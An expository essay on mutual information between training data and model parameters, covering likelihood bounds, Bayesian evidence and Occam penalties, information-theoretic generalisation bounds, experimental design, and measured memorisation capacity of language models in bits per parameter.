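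Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, reach the same conclusion within a framework otherwise close to Shimazaki's. They too describe the likelihood term as a bound on information that tightens as the model improves. But they note that the mutual information term for the parameters is zero when a learner replaces a distribution over them with a single value.

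Shimazaki's claim therefore needs W to vary with Y. Shimazaki says that W\* is a function of Y, but lets Y stand for either one sample or the whole dataset. This ambiguity is harmless in most of the derivations, since the log-likelihoods of independent samples add up, but it matters here because parameters learned from a thousand samples are the same for each of them. Some parameters in Shimazaki's model change with every sample, such as those that adjust the prior to the current context, and these can carry information about a single Y. For the others, the input to the channel has to be the whole dataset D, and the average has to run over all the datasets the learner might have received.

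### Ten tosses of a fair coin

Suppose the dataset is ten tosses of a fair coin, and the learner models them as independent tosses that each come up heads with probability w. The maximum likelihood estimate W is the observed frequency of heads. All 1,024 sequences are equally likely, so H(D) is 10 bits. Since the sequence determines W, the parameter information is just the entropy of W:

$$I(D;W) = H(W) = 2.71 \text{ bits}$$

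There are eleven possible frequencies, but those near one half are much more common than the rest, so this is less than log₂ 11 ≈ 3.46 bits.

To find the likelihood bound, note that the model describes a sequence with frequency W using

$$-\log_2 p(D|W) = 10\left[-W\log_2 W-(1-W)\log_2(1-W)\right]$$

bits. Averaged over all datasets, this is 9.23 bits, so the bound is 10 − 9.23 = 0.77 bits.

The remaining 1.94 bits is the mismatch. If W is 0.5, for instance, the sequence had exactly five heads. There are 252 such sequences, which leaves 7.98 bits of uncertainty. The model with w = 0.5 spreads its probability evenly over all 1,024 possible sequences, so its uncertainty is 10 bits.

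The right-hand side of the formula is the entropy of ten tosses under the fitted model. *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* (2025) gives the general rule that when one fits a maximum entropy model by likelihood, the average code length for the data equals the model's entropy, which isn't true of models in general. In the coin example, reading the likelihood as −H(D|W) therefore replaces the true average remaining uncertainty of 7.29 bits with the model's 9.23 bits.

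The mismatch grows with more data. The parameter information rises from about 4.37 bits for 100 tosses to 6.03 bits for 1,000, while the bound approaches about 0.72 bits. If the learner instead estimates the mean of Gaussian samples with known variance, the bound is exactly half a nat (also about 0.72 bits), while the information is infinite.

Learning rules can also rank differently by likelihood than by information. Suppose a learner writes heads as 1 and tails as 0, reads the ten tosses as the digits of a binary fraction, and uses the result as w. Alternating tosses that start with heads would give 0.1010101010 in binary, or about 0.67. A w chosen this way identifies the whole sequence but is usually a poor estimate of the probability of heads.

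| How the learner chooses w | Parameter information | Likelihood bound |
|---|---|---|
| Always one half | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Observed frequency of heads | 2.71 bits | 0.77 bits |
| Whole sequence as a binary fraction | 10 bits | −1.9 bits |

Switching from the binary fraction to the observed frequency raises the bound by about 2.7 bits but lowers the information by 7.3 bits. Maximum likelihood selects the middle rule, which has an intermediate amount of information.

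### Information about noise

None of the 2.71 bits helps to predict new tosses, because the coin is fair in every dataset and the frequency of heads differs from one half only by chance. A learner that sees seven heads in ten tosses sets w to 0.7 and describes those tosses in 8.81 bits, 1.19 fewer than with w at one half. This gain in likelihood is the result of overfitting, since the same model needs 11.26 bits on average for ten new tosses, compared with 10 bits if w had stayed at one half.

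Language models can store noise in the same way on a much larger scale. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings of independent random symbols, which contain no pattern to learn. They measured memorisation as the true entropy of the training data minus the number of bits the trained model needed to describe it, the calculation that gave 0.77 bits for the coin. A half-precision model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, and models of this type stored roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. By the Barber-Agakov argument, such estimates are lower bounds on the information the parameters hold.

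Morris and colleagues also define a way to separate useful information from noise. Let θ be the true process that generated the data. The parameter information then has two parts:

$$I(D;W) = I(\theta;W) + I(D;W|\theta)$$

The first part, which they call generalisation, is information about the process. The second, unintended memorisation, is information about the particular dataset that remains once the process is known. If the coin is always fair, θ never varies, so the first part is zero.

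If each dataset came from a different coin, some of the information would be useful. Suppose the coins' probabilities of heads are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learner again records the frequency in ten tosses. All eleven frequencies are now equally likely, so W carries 3.46 bits. Of these, 1.23 bits are about the coin and 2.23 bits are sampling noise. The likelihood bound is 2.00 bits, between the useful part and the total. A likelihood alone can't separate the two parts, because it depends only on how well the model fits the observed tosses.

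### What survives of the identification

For a given generative model, maximum likelihood maximises the Barber-Agakov lower bound on the information between data and parameters. It picks, for every possible dataset, the w that makes that dataset most probable, so no other rule for choosing w can give a higher average log-likelihood or a higher bound. If the bound is positive, the parameters must hold at least that much information about the data. Calculating the bound requires H(D), which Morris and colleagues could work out for random strings but which is unknown for natural images or text.

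The bound usually can't be exact for a point estimate, because the mismatch vanishes only if the learner recovers w from every dataset drawn from the model with setting w. Ten tosses of a coin with w = 0.7 often give six or eight heads, and the learner then estimates a different w. Better optimisation won't remove the mismatch, because it comes from keeping a single value of w when the data determine w only roughly.

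There is a related problem in which likelihood and information do have the same maximum. Kinney and Atwal (2012), in *Parametric inference in the large data limit using maximally informative models*, consider a system that filters a signal and produces a noisy measurement. The signal might be an image and the measurement whether a retinal cell fires. If R is the filter's output and M the measurement, then with unlimited data the average log-likelihood is

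$$I(R;M) - \text{mismatch} - H(M)$$

The mismatch is the divergence between the true noise and the assumed noise. If the researcher assumes the wrong noise and keeps it fixed, maximum likelihood usually picks the wrong filter, even with unlimited data. If the noise model can adapt freely, the mismatch goes to zero for every filter, and the filter with the highest likelihood is also the most informative.

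Even then, maximising information leaves some parameters undetermined that likelihood with a known noise model would determine, because doubling a filter's output or adding a constant to it doesn't change the information. Researchers used this method on measurements from about 50,000 mutant sequences to study how a protein binds to DNA in the bacterium *E. coli*, and they could infer the binding energies only up to an unknown scale and additive constant.

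Kinney and Atwal maximise the information between a model's predictions and the measurements. The parameters define the filter and stay the same for all the data, as the weights do in independent component analysis. The result therefore supports a link between likelihood and information, but not the link between data and parameters that Shimazaki proposed.

A scientist who wants I(D;W) itself to be large can choose a model that makes it large before fitting it. Mattingly, Evans and Cossio (2026), in *Measurement-limited learning of conformational heterogeneity in cryo-electron microscopy*, do this for molecules that can take many shapes. Each noisy image shows one molecule, and the aim is to learn how common each shape is. The parameters are the proportions of a set of representative shapes, and the latent variable is the shape of the molecule in each image. They choose the representative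 shapes that maximise the information between the proportions and the images, averaged over images simulated from the model. Because the model generates these images, its likelihood matches their true conditional distribution.

Adding shapes gives the model more proportions to learn. But if two shapes produce nearly identical images, the data can't show how common each one is, and the extra parameter adds little information. Mattingly and colleagues write this as

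$$I(W;D) = I(W;X) - I(W;X|D)$$

Here X lists the shapes behind all the images. The first term is the information about the proportions that one would gain by seeing every shape directly, and the second is the part lost because the images leave some shapes ambiguous. In a one-dimensional version with Gaussian noise, the best spacing between shapes depends mainly on the noise. The spacing shrinks only as 1/√(log n) as the number of images n grows, so a much larger dataset justifies only a slightly finer model.

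This calculation gives the proportions a prior and a posterior that has some width. The information is then finite even though the proportions are continuous, and it measures how much the images are expected to narrow the range of plausible values.

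## What does Bayesian evidence say about information in the parameters?

Adding parameters to a model can only improve its best fit, so maximum likelihood never favours the simpler of two models when one is a special case of the other. The Bayesian evidence p(D) can favour the simpler model because it averages the likelihood over the prior. On average, the penalty for the extra freedom equals the parameter information.

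### The evidence identity

Bayes' theorem gives p(D) = p(D|w)p(w)/p(w|D) for any w with a non-zero posterior probability. Taking logarithms and averaging over the posterior gives

$$\log p(D) = E_{W|D}\left[\log p(D|W)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[p(w|D)\,\|\,p(w)\right]$$

The first term measures how well parameters from the posterior fit the data. The second is the Bayesian surprise for the parameters instead of the latent variables. The identity is exact. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) derives it the same way as the ELBO.

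Averaged over the datasets that the model itself generates, this surprise is the parameter information:

$$E\left[\log p(D)\right] = E\left[\log p(D|W)\right] - I(W;D)$$

*A Framework for Strategic Discovery of Credible Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2024) describes Bayesian evidence as a trade-off between how well a model fits the data and how much information the data provide about its parameters.

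In one of MacKay's examples, the whole difference in evidence between two models comes from the penalty. The data are the numbers −1, 3, 7, 11. The first model adds a fixed whole number each time, and the second calculates each number from the previous one with a cubic formula whose coefficients are fractions. Both can fit the data perfectly. Specifying the first model's starting value and step, each from 101 possibilities, takes 13.3 bits. Specifying the second model's starting value and three fractions takes about 38.5 bits. If the two models were equally plausible beforehand, the 25-bit difference makes the odds about forty million to one in favour of the first.

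When the fit isn't perfect, the evidence depends on both the fit and the penalty. Suppose one model assumes that a coin is fair, and another allows any probability of heads between 0 and 1, all equally plausible. The table gives −log₂ of the probability that each model assigns to a particular sequence of ten tosses, so smaller numbers are better.

| Heads in ten tosses | Fair coin | Unknown coin, best fit | Unknown coin, evidence |
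|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 bits | 10 bits | 11.44 bits |
| 7 | 10 bits | 8.81 bits | 10.37 bits |
| 8 | 10 bits | 7.22 bits | 8.95 bits |

With seven heads, the unknown coin fits better but the fair coin has the higher evidence. With eight heads, the unknown coin's better fit outweighs the penalty for its extra parameter, so it has the higher evidence.

Rougier and Priebe (2019), in *The exact form of the ‘Ockham factor’ in model selection*, call the gap between the best fit and the evidence "flexibility". If ŵ is the fitted value at the peak of the posterior, then

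$$\text{flexibility} = \log\frac{p(\hat w|D)}{p(\hat w)}$$

This makes MacKay's Occam factor exact, without assuming that the posterior has a single sharp peak. For seven heads, the flexibility is about 1.6 bits and the Bayesian surprise is 0.92 bits. The two penalties differ because the flexibility is subtracted from the fit of the best parameter value, while the Bayesian surprise is subtracted from the average fit over the posterior. The average fit is lower than the best fit, and that gap accounts for the rest of the 1.6 bits.

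### Why the sign changes

Shimazaki's argument gave the log-likelihood a positive connection with parameter information, whereas here the information lowers the evidence. Moving the terms around shows that both come from the same equation:

$$I(W;D) = H(D) + E\left[\log p(D|W)\right]$$

Shimazaki treats H(D) as a property of the world that learning can't change. A higher average likelihood then means more information, provided that the model's likelihood is the true conditional distribution. In Bayesian model comparison, H(D) is the entropy of the datasets that a model predicts, so it differs between models. It equals minus the model's average log evidence. If two models fit equally well on average, the one whose parameters carry more information about the data spreads its predictions over more datasets and has lower average log evidence.

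When the data come from the world and not from the model, the average surprise is I(W;D) plus the divergence between the average posterior and the prior. The penalty is therefore at least as large as the information, and it is larger if the prior is systematically misplaced.

It may still seem odd to penalise a model for learning, and the penalty isn't confined to information about noise. For ten tosses of an unknown coin, I(W;D) is exactly the 1.23 bits that Morris and colleagues would count as generalisation. Sampling noise adds nothing to this figure, because a posterior with the right width reflects the uncertainty that the noise causes about the coin.

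The reason for the penalty becomes clearer if the data arrive one at a time:

$$\log p(D) = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(Y_i\,|\,Y_1,\dots,Y_{i-1})$$

Each term scores a prediction made from the earlier samples alone. Someone who knew w from the start would predict better on average, and the penalty I(W;D) is the average total advantage they would have. A model that needs to learn a lot makes poor predictions while it is learning, and these lower the evidence.

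*Parsimonious Inference* (2021) turns this into the principle that a learner should gain as little information from the training data as possible. Its objective rewards the information that a model's explanations provide about the training data, and penalises both changes in beliefs about the parameters and the information needed to describe the model. The reward keeps the principle from favouring a learner that learns nothing from its data.

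### How fast parameter information grows

Suppose a learner wants to know the mean w of a Gaussian variable whose noise variance σ² is known. The prior for w is also Gaussian with variance σ², so it is worth as much as one sample. Each new sample adds 1/σ² to the precision, the reciprocal of the variance, and after n samples the posterior variance is σ²/(1 + n). The entropy of a Gaussian depends only on its variance, so

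$$I(W;D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2/(1+n)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+n)$$

This is 2 bits for 15 samples, where the posterior is a quarter as wide as the prior, and 4 bits for 255, where it is a sixteenth as wide. The first sample provides half a bit, the fifteenth about 0.05 bits and the 255th about 0.003. The total is finite, unlike that of the maximum likelihood estimate, because the posterior is too wide to preserve the infinitely many digits of the sample average, most of which reflect noise.

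Bertrand Clarke and Andrew Barron proved in 1990 that smooth models with d parameters follow the same pattern once n is large:

$$I(W;D) \approx \frac{d}{2}\log\frac{n}{2\pi e} + H(W) + \tfrac{1}{2}E\left[\log\det J(W)\right]$$

J is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sharply the probability of one sample depends on the parameters. For the Gaussian mean it is 1/σ², and the formula reduces to ½ log n. Only the first term grows with the data, so each doubling of the dataset adds half a bit per parameter. The factor of one half comes from the error in each parameter shrinking as 1/√n. If the model has a sharp boundary, such as an unknown maximum sample value, the error can shrink as 1/n, and each doubling adds one bit.

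William Bialek, Ilya Nemenman and Naftali Tishby found the same growth in 2001 when they asked how much the past of a sequence reveals about its future. If the samples are independent once w is known, the past can help predict the future only through w. An unlimited future would reveal w completely, so the information that n samples carry about that future equals I(W;D).

Information about the parameters can't grow logarithmically from the first sample. Herschkowitz and Nadal, in *Unsupervised and Supervised Clustering*, study points in many dimensions that form two clusters along one hidden direction, which is the parameter. They prove that the information can grow at most in proportion to the number of points, and calculate that it grows at this maximum rate at first. In their example, this phase lasts until there are about 2.1 points per dimension. Each point adds the same amount of information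 because the points are not yet redundant. The total is still too small to locate the direction, and a typical guess consistent with the data is no closer to it than a random one. When the points greatly outnumber the dimensions, the growth becomes logarithmic.

Large neural networks often have more weights than training examples, and many different settings of the weights compute the same function. The Clarke-Barron formula assumes that neither is true, so setting d to a network's parameter count in (d/2) log n doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much the network has learned.

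For smaller models, the formula leads to a popular shortcut, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\log p(D) \approx \log p(D|\hat w) - \frac{d}{2}\log n$$

For the coin with seven heads, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) gives −10.47 bits, compared with an exact value of −10.37. It can be much further off because it ignores the prior over the parameters. Rougier and Priebe advise against using it in place of the exact penalty, even where the two agree in the limit of large n. Researchers still use it where the evidence is hard to compute. For example, *Learning to Infer* (2026) constructs a neural network that chooses among models by their fit minus (d/2) log n, adjusted for each model's prior probability.

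### Choosing what to observe

The model, prior and experiment together determine I(W;D), the mutual information between the parameters and the data, so once they are fixed, a learner using Bayes' theorem has nothing left to maximise. But someone planning an experiment can still choose what to measure. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed comparing experiments by the information they are expected to provide about the parameters, which is I(W;D) calculated before the data arrive.

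Suppose we want to find the quietest of 16 sound levels that a person can hear. Each level is equally likely to be this threshold, and the person never makes a mistake. Playing the quietest sound provides only 0.34 bits of information on average, because the person probably won't hear it. Playing level 8 provides one bit, and four sounds that each halve the remaining range are enough to find the threshold.

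Choosing each query in the light of the earlier answers is called active learning. When the aim is to maximise information, researchers call it infomax learning, although the quantity is no longer the one that Linsker maximised. If a is the next query and Y the response, the learner chooses the a that maximises

$$I(W;Y\,|\,a,D) = H(Y\,|\,a,D) - H(Y\,|\,W,a,D)$$

The first term favours queries whose outcome is uncertain. The second rules out those that would stay uncertain even if the parameters were known, such as a query answered by a coin toss. The best query is one on which plausible parameter settings make confident but conflicting predictions.

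In linear regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior covariance depends on the inputs but not on the responses, so the experimenter loses nothing by choosing all the inputs in advance. Jha, Ashwood and Pillow (2023), in *Active Learning for Discrete Latent Variable Models*, show that the responses do matter when each one comes from one of K linear regressions and the learner can't see which. If an input is perpendicular to all the regression weights, the response doesn't help identify the regression that produced it. When the K regressions are equally common, such an input provides only 1/K as much Fisher information as one of the same size that identifies the regression. In high dimensions most random inputs are nearly perpendicular to any given set of weights, so choosing inputs carefully matters more.

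They also simulated a mouse that switches between three hidden states, each with its own rule for turning the strength of a stimulus into a choice between two responses. Strengths could range from −5 to 5, but infomax learning rarely chose values beyond ±3, because the mouse would make almost the same choice there in every state. A model fitted to 400 trials with chosen stimuli identified the hidden states in 100 new trials far more accurately than one fitted to 400 trials with random stimuli. The method needed up to 20 seconds to choose each stimulus, whereas real mice in such experiments do a trial every 1 to 10 seconds. Running the calculation in five parallel parts made it about five times faster.

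The result depends on having roughly the right model. When Jha and colleagues chose stimuli as if the mouse had only one state, learning was still better than with random stimuli but clearly worse than with the full model.

The best input also depends on which parameters the experimenter wants to know. Póczos and Lőrincz (2008), in *D-optimal Bayesian Interrogation for Parameter and Noise Identification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that the best inputs for learning a network's weights are basically the worst for estimating the noise that disturbs it, and vice versa. A strong input makes the response depend heavily on the unknown weights, so the noise is harder to estimate. When the weights have no input or earlier activity to act on, the response shows the noise directly.

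### Choosing the prior

One can also choose the prior to maximise I(W;D). José Bernardo proposed this in 1979 for scientists who want their prior to influence the conclusions as little as possible. If the data are expected to be very informative under a prior, the conclusions will depend a lot on the data. Bernardo took the limit of unlimited data and called the result a reference prior.

For a smooth model with one parameter, only the last two terms of the Clarke-Barron formula depend on the prior. They equal a constant minus the divergence of the prior from a density proportional to √J(w), so the information is largest when the prior is that density, which statisticians already knew as the Jeffreys prior. For a coin it is proportional to 1/√(w(1 − w)), so it gives extra weight to coins that nearly always land the same way. Balasubramanian (1996), in *Statistical Inference, Occam’s Razor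 and Statistical Mechanics*, interprets the Jeffreys prior as uniform over the probability distributions that a model can produce, instead of over the parameter values. Near w = 0, a small change in w greatly changes what one can expect from the coin, so the distributions there are easier to tell apart.

*Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (2017) finds that with limited data, the best prior is instead zero over most of the parameter space. For a single toss, the best prior puts half its weight on a coin that always lands heads and half on one that always lands tails. The toss then identifies the coin and provides a full bit, compared with 0.28 bits under a flat prior. The next table covers ten tosses, with each average taken over the datasets that the prior predicts.

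| Prior for the probability of heads | Average log-likelihood | Parameter information | Average log evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly one half | −10 bits | 0 bits | −10 bits |
| Flat | −7.2 bits | 1.23 bits | −8.4 bits |
| Jeffreys | −5.6 bits | 1.52 bits | −7.1 bits |
| One third each on 0, ½ and 1 | −3.3 bits | 1.58 bits | −4.9 bits |

Three well-separated possibilities provide more information than either continuous prior, and a better choice of points would provide more still. Ten tosses can't distinguish a coin with w = 0.5 from one with w = 0.55, so spreading weight over both adds possibilities that the data can barely tell apart. In models with several parameters, the same effect removes whole directions in the parameter space. For example, if an experiment can't resolve two decay rates, a prior that treats them as separate gains little. *Maximizing the information learned from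 finite data selects a simple model* thus arrives at simple models without appealing to overfitting, by maximising the same quantity that acts as a penalty in the evidence.

The last column of the table rises with the information, even though the penalty still applies, because the average log-likelihood rises even faster. Each row describes different datasets, so we can't use the rows to rank the priors as explanations of any one dataset. For a particular sequence with seven heads, for example, the three-point prior has the lowest log evidence of the four, at −11.6 bits.

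A strict Bayesian would object to such priors for other reasons. The best prior changes with the number of planned tosses, but what someone believes about a coin shouldn't depend on how often they intend to toss it. The three-point prior also assigns zero probability to w = 0.7, and no number of tosses can change that. It makes more sense as a description of what an experiment can resolve than as a belief about the coin.

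### Does high evidence predict good generalisation?

MacKay (1991) recommended the evidence as an objective way to compare neural networks with different architectures. It uses only the training data, so none has to be held back for testing. Rougier and Priebe argue from decision theory that, if all wrong choices are equally bad and the models are equally plausible beforehand, choosing the model with the highest evidence gives the best chance of picking the true one. They find the case for using it to choose a predictive model suggestive but not compelling. *A Framework for Strategic Discovery of Credible Neural Network Surrogate Models* recommends the evidence over test-set performance, and *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators* (2026) also treats it as the criterion for choosing between equally plausible models.

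Lotfi and colleagues object that the evidence measures how likely the prior was to generate the training data, whereas a user wants to know how well the posterior will predict new data. In the Gaussian example, making the prior ten times as wide barely changes the posterior after 15 samples, but it lowers the log evidence by about 3.3 bits if the sample mean is near zero. Two models can therefore make nearly identical predictions and have very different evidence.

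The evidence can also favour the worse model. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, and fitted models with three and nine frequencies. The larger model, which had the correct form, predicted new points better once it had seen about 50. But the log evidence was 53.8 nats for the smaller model and 28.9 for the larger one, and on average the evidence kept favouring the smaller model until there were 297 points. The larger model's first predictions were so poor that it took hundreds of good ones to make up for them.

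Lotfi and colleagues found a similar problem with 25 image-recognition networks. When the prior kept the weights close to zero, networks with higher evidence tended to be more accurate on test images. As the prior became weaker, the correlation turned negative, although the networks' accuracy hardly changed. This result is less clear-cut than the one with waves, because nobody can compute the exact evidence for such networks. They used an approximation that fits a Gaussian around one peak of the posterior, which they say penalises large networks too heavily.

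As a partial remedy, they propose dropping the early terms from the sum of predictions and keeping only

$$\log p(Y_m,\dots,Y_n\,|\,Y_1,\dots,Y_{m-1})$$

This conditional evidence doesn't penalise a model for what it learned from the first m − 1 samples. With m = 85 in the wave example, it favoured the correct model by 28.9 nats to 11.45. It also correlated positively with the accuracy of the image networks under both strong and weak priors, although the largest networks, which were overconfident, did not fit the trend well.

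Fong and Holmes prove in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the evidence is equivalent to a form of cross-validation that holds out every possible subset of the data and averages over subsets of all sizes. The evidence therefore tests a model's predictions on held-out data, but it gives predictions made after training on almost none of the data the same weight as those made after training on almost all of it.

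Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, replies that the conditional version can fail too. With unlimited data, the evidence per sample and the held-out score converge to the same value, so they rank models alike. With finite data, even a lot of it, a model may do badly because its prior conflicts with the data or because no setting of its parameters is right. More data fixes only the first problem. If the model with the better prior is also further from the truth, early predictions favour it but later ones don't. Leaving out some of the early terms therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest rank the models correctly.

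Both sides accept the identity but disagree about whether to penalize a model for the information its parameters gain from the data. The answer depends on the purpose. The penalty should count when comparing fixed hypotheses or when seeking a model that predicts well from the first sample. It is mostly irrelevant when using a model that is already trained, although the amount of information a network absorbed from its training data can still matter for bounds on its future errors.

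A better prior can remove much of the conflict. In the wave example, the true coefficients were smaller at higher frequencies, but the larger model's prior was the same for all frequencies. When Lotfi and colleagues gave the model a prior that shrank the coefficients in the same way as the true ones, it predicted well with both few and many points and had higher evidence than the original version. After 50 points, the two versions fitted the data almost equally well, but the new version's posterior had moved less from its prior.

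## Should a learner store more or less information about its training data?

The generalisation gap is a learner's average loss on new data minus its average loss on the training data. It can be large when the learner has memorised its examples. *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms* (Xu and Raginsky, 2017) proves that this gap is small if the parameters carry little information about the dataset.

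### A bound on the generalisation gap

The loss measures how badly a setting of the parameters does on one sample. In classification, for example, it can be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. If the n training samples are independent, then

$$|\text{gap}| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\, I(D;W)}{n}}$$

The information is in nats, and the gap is an average over the datasets the learner might have received. The number σ limits how much the loss varies from sample to sample. Its tails can be no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For losses between 0 and 1, σ = 1/2 always works. A learner that stores 200 nats (about 289 bits) about 10,000 samples therefore has a gap of at most

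$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times \tfrac14 \times 200}{10{,}000}} = 0.1$$

If it makes errors on 5% of its training data, it should make errors on no more than 15% of new data, on average.

The proof compares the learner with one whose parameters are independent of the dataset. For that learner the gap would be zero on average, because the training data would be no different from new data. I(D;W) is the divergence of the real pairs of datasets and parameters from such independent pairs. A standard inequality for this divergence gives, for any positive λ,

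$$\lambda\,|\text{gap}| \leq I(D;W) + \frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2n}$$

The last term accounts for chance, since even an unrelated dataset can be easier or harder than average. Setting λ to √(2nI(D;W))/σ minimizes the limit on the gap and gives the bound.

For large models the bound is often too loose to be useful. The language model that stored about 25 million bits of random symbols held at least 17 million nats. For that model, the bound on the error rate is below 1 only with more than about 8.7 million independent samples, and lowering it to 0.1 takes about 870 million.

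Xu and Raginsky also use the bound to design learners. They add I(D;W)/β to the training loss, where β sets how much the learner may store to improve its fit. The learner can't compute I(D;W) without knowing where the data come from, so they replace it with the average divergence of the learner's distribution over parameters from a fixed prior, which is never smaller. The best learner then gives each w a probability proportional to

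$$p(w)\,e^{-\beta \times \text{training loss}}$$

If the loss is −log p(y|w) and β = n, this is Bayes' theorem. The divergence that replaced I(D;W) is the Bayesian surprise that lowers the evidence. A Bayesian posterior is the best compromise between fit and storage when storing one nat is penalized as much as raising the average loss by 1/n.

The bound guarantees a small gap when I(D;W) is small, but a large I(D;W) does not imply a large gap. A program could copy the training data into the last digits of the weights without noticeably changing the predictions. This would make I(D;W) very large but leave the gap as it was.

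### When the information is infinite

*The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) points out that the bound is vacuous for many deterministic algorithms, because I(D;W) can be infinite when the weights are real numbers. This can happen even when W is just the average of 10,000 measurements, although the average hardly depends on any one of them.

One remedy is to round the weights or add noise to them, and Xu and Raginsky analyse both. Another is to measure how much information the weights contain about each sample separately, as *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (2019) does. The average of n Gaussian measurements contains ½ log(n/(n − 1)) nats about each one. For 10,000 measurements this is 0.00005 nats, and the bound on the generalization gap is 0.005 for losses between 0 and 1. *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*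 (2021) extends the method to groups of samples and proves that larger groups never give a tighter bound.

In 2020, Thomas Steinke and Lydia Zakynthinou proposed a third remedy, conditional mutual information. Suppose someone collects n pairs of samples and tosses a fair coin for each pair to decide which member goes into the training set. An observer then sees all 2n samples and the trained weights. The conditional mutual information is what the weights tell this observer about the coin tosses. It can't exceed one bit per pair, however many digits the weights have. For losses between 0 and 1,

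$$|\text{gap}| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2\, I(\text{tosses};W\,|\,\text{pairs})}{n}}$$

For example, suppose a learner has to find the concentration above which a chemical test is positive, and chooses the lowest concentration that gave a positive result in its training data. It copies a real number from the data, so I(D;W) is infinite. But the observer already knows all the concentrations. The lowest positive concentration in the whole collection is in the training set half the time. If it isn't, the next lowest has at least an even chance of being there, and so on. Learning which one the learner chose therefore gives the observer at most 2 bits, or 1.39 nats, however many pairs there are. With 10,000 pairs the gap is at most 0.017.

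The repair doesn't always work. If a learner reports the exact average of its real-valued samples, the observer could in principle work out which members of the pairs were used, because different selections almost never have the same average. The conditional mutual information is then at its maximum of n bits, and the bound is 1.18, which is useless for a loss that can't exceed 1. Measuring the information in the learner's predictions instead of its weights can avoid this problem.

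### Useful information and sample noise

These bounds don't imply that a learner should store nothing about its training data. Xu and Raginsky write the expected loss on new data as the training loss plus the gap, and a learner usually can't minimise both terms at once. If I(D;W) is zero, the gap is zero too, but only because the learner ignores its data and does equally badly on old and new samples.

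The amount a learner needs to store depends on how much there is to learn about the process that generated its data. Let θ again be that process. W depends on θ only through the dataset D, so I(θ;W) can't be larger than I(D;W). For example, to identify which of 1,000 equally likely processes generated its data, a learner has to store about 10 bits.

The cases for more and for less are compatible, because they concern the two parts of the parameter information that Morris and colleagues separate: generalisation, I(θ;W), and unintended memorisation, I(D;W|θ). In Xu and Raginsky's bound the process is fixed, so I(θ;W) is zero and all the information is about the particular sample. If we now let θ vary and average over it, the bound becomes

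$$\text{average } |\text{gap}| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\, I(D;W|\theta)}{n}}$$

The bound does not include information about the process, so a learner can store any amount of information about θ without loosening the bound, as long as it doesn't also store details specific to the sample.

In practice it is hard to get one without the other. Consider again a Gaussian mean with 255 samples and a prior as wide as the noise in one sample. The samples contain 4 bits about the mean, and their exact average keeps all 4, along with infinitely many digits of sampling error. Adding noise to the average removes some of each:

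| Variance of the added noise, relative to the sampling error | Information about the mean | Information about the particular sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 bits | infinite |
| One tenth | 3.93 bits | 1.73 bits |
| Equal | 3.50 bits | 0.50 bits |
| Ten times | 2.30 bits | 0.07 bits |

Adding a little noise to the learned parameters removes almost no useful information, because the digits it obscures are mostly sampling error. Beyond that point, each further reduction in memorisation removes more of the useful information.

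### How much a language model can memorise

For real data nobody knows θ, so the split is hard to measure. Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on random strings, because everything a model stores about them is memorisation. As they increased the amount of random data, the number of stored bits rose and then levelled off at what they took to be the model's capacity. This was about 3.51 bits per parameter for 16-bit weights and 3.83 for 32-bit weights, so doubling the precision added only 9%.

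The study covers models with 500,000 to 1.5 billion parameters, but its capacity estimate comes from those with up to about 20 million. The study used the largest models to check a prediction about membership inference, the task of working out whether a given text was in the training data. This task is close to the observer's task in conditional mutual information.

With real text, a model can also save bits by learning the language. Morris and colleagues therefore counted as unintended memorisation only the information a model held about a text beyond what a reference model held, using the reference model to approximate the process that generated the text. The models mostly memorised small datasets. As the dataset grew, unintended memorisation increased until it reached the model's capacity, then decreased as the model began to generalise. Around the same point, the loss on new text rose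 before falling again, a pattern known as double descent. Their explanation is that a model with no room left to store examples separately has to save space by using what the examples have in common.

Three studies measured capacity in other settings. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, also used random strings but started from trained models. They either adjusted all the weights or trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, taught one-layer transformers random facts, each linking a subject and a relation to an object, and looked for the smallest model that could recall every fact. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers to attach random labels to random inputs.

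| Study | What the model had to store | Training | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | All weights, from scratch | 3.51 (16-bit), 3.83 (32-bit) |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings | All weights of a trained model | 3.95 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings | Adapter only | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, with perfect recall | All weights, up to 40,000 passes | 2.04 to 2.19 |
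| Song and Ye | Random labels | All weights, with strong weight decay and dropout | 0.785 |

Part of the difference comes from what counts as stored. Morris and Tan give credit for partly remembered strings, whereas Basareh and colleagues require every answer to be right. Tan's results show how much this can matter. An adapter on a model with half a billion parameters stored 98% of the content of 800 strings, or about 1 bit per adapter parameter. Given 3,200 strings, it stored only 54% of their content, but this came to 2.2 bits per adapter parameter.

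The figures also depend on training. Tan and colleagues got figures 14 to 34% lower when they stopped after 16,000 steps instead of 256,000, and the figures were still rising slowly at the end. Song and Ye used weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Both make it harder to store arbitrary details and probably explain some of the low figure, although Song and Ye didn't test this separately.

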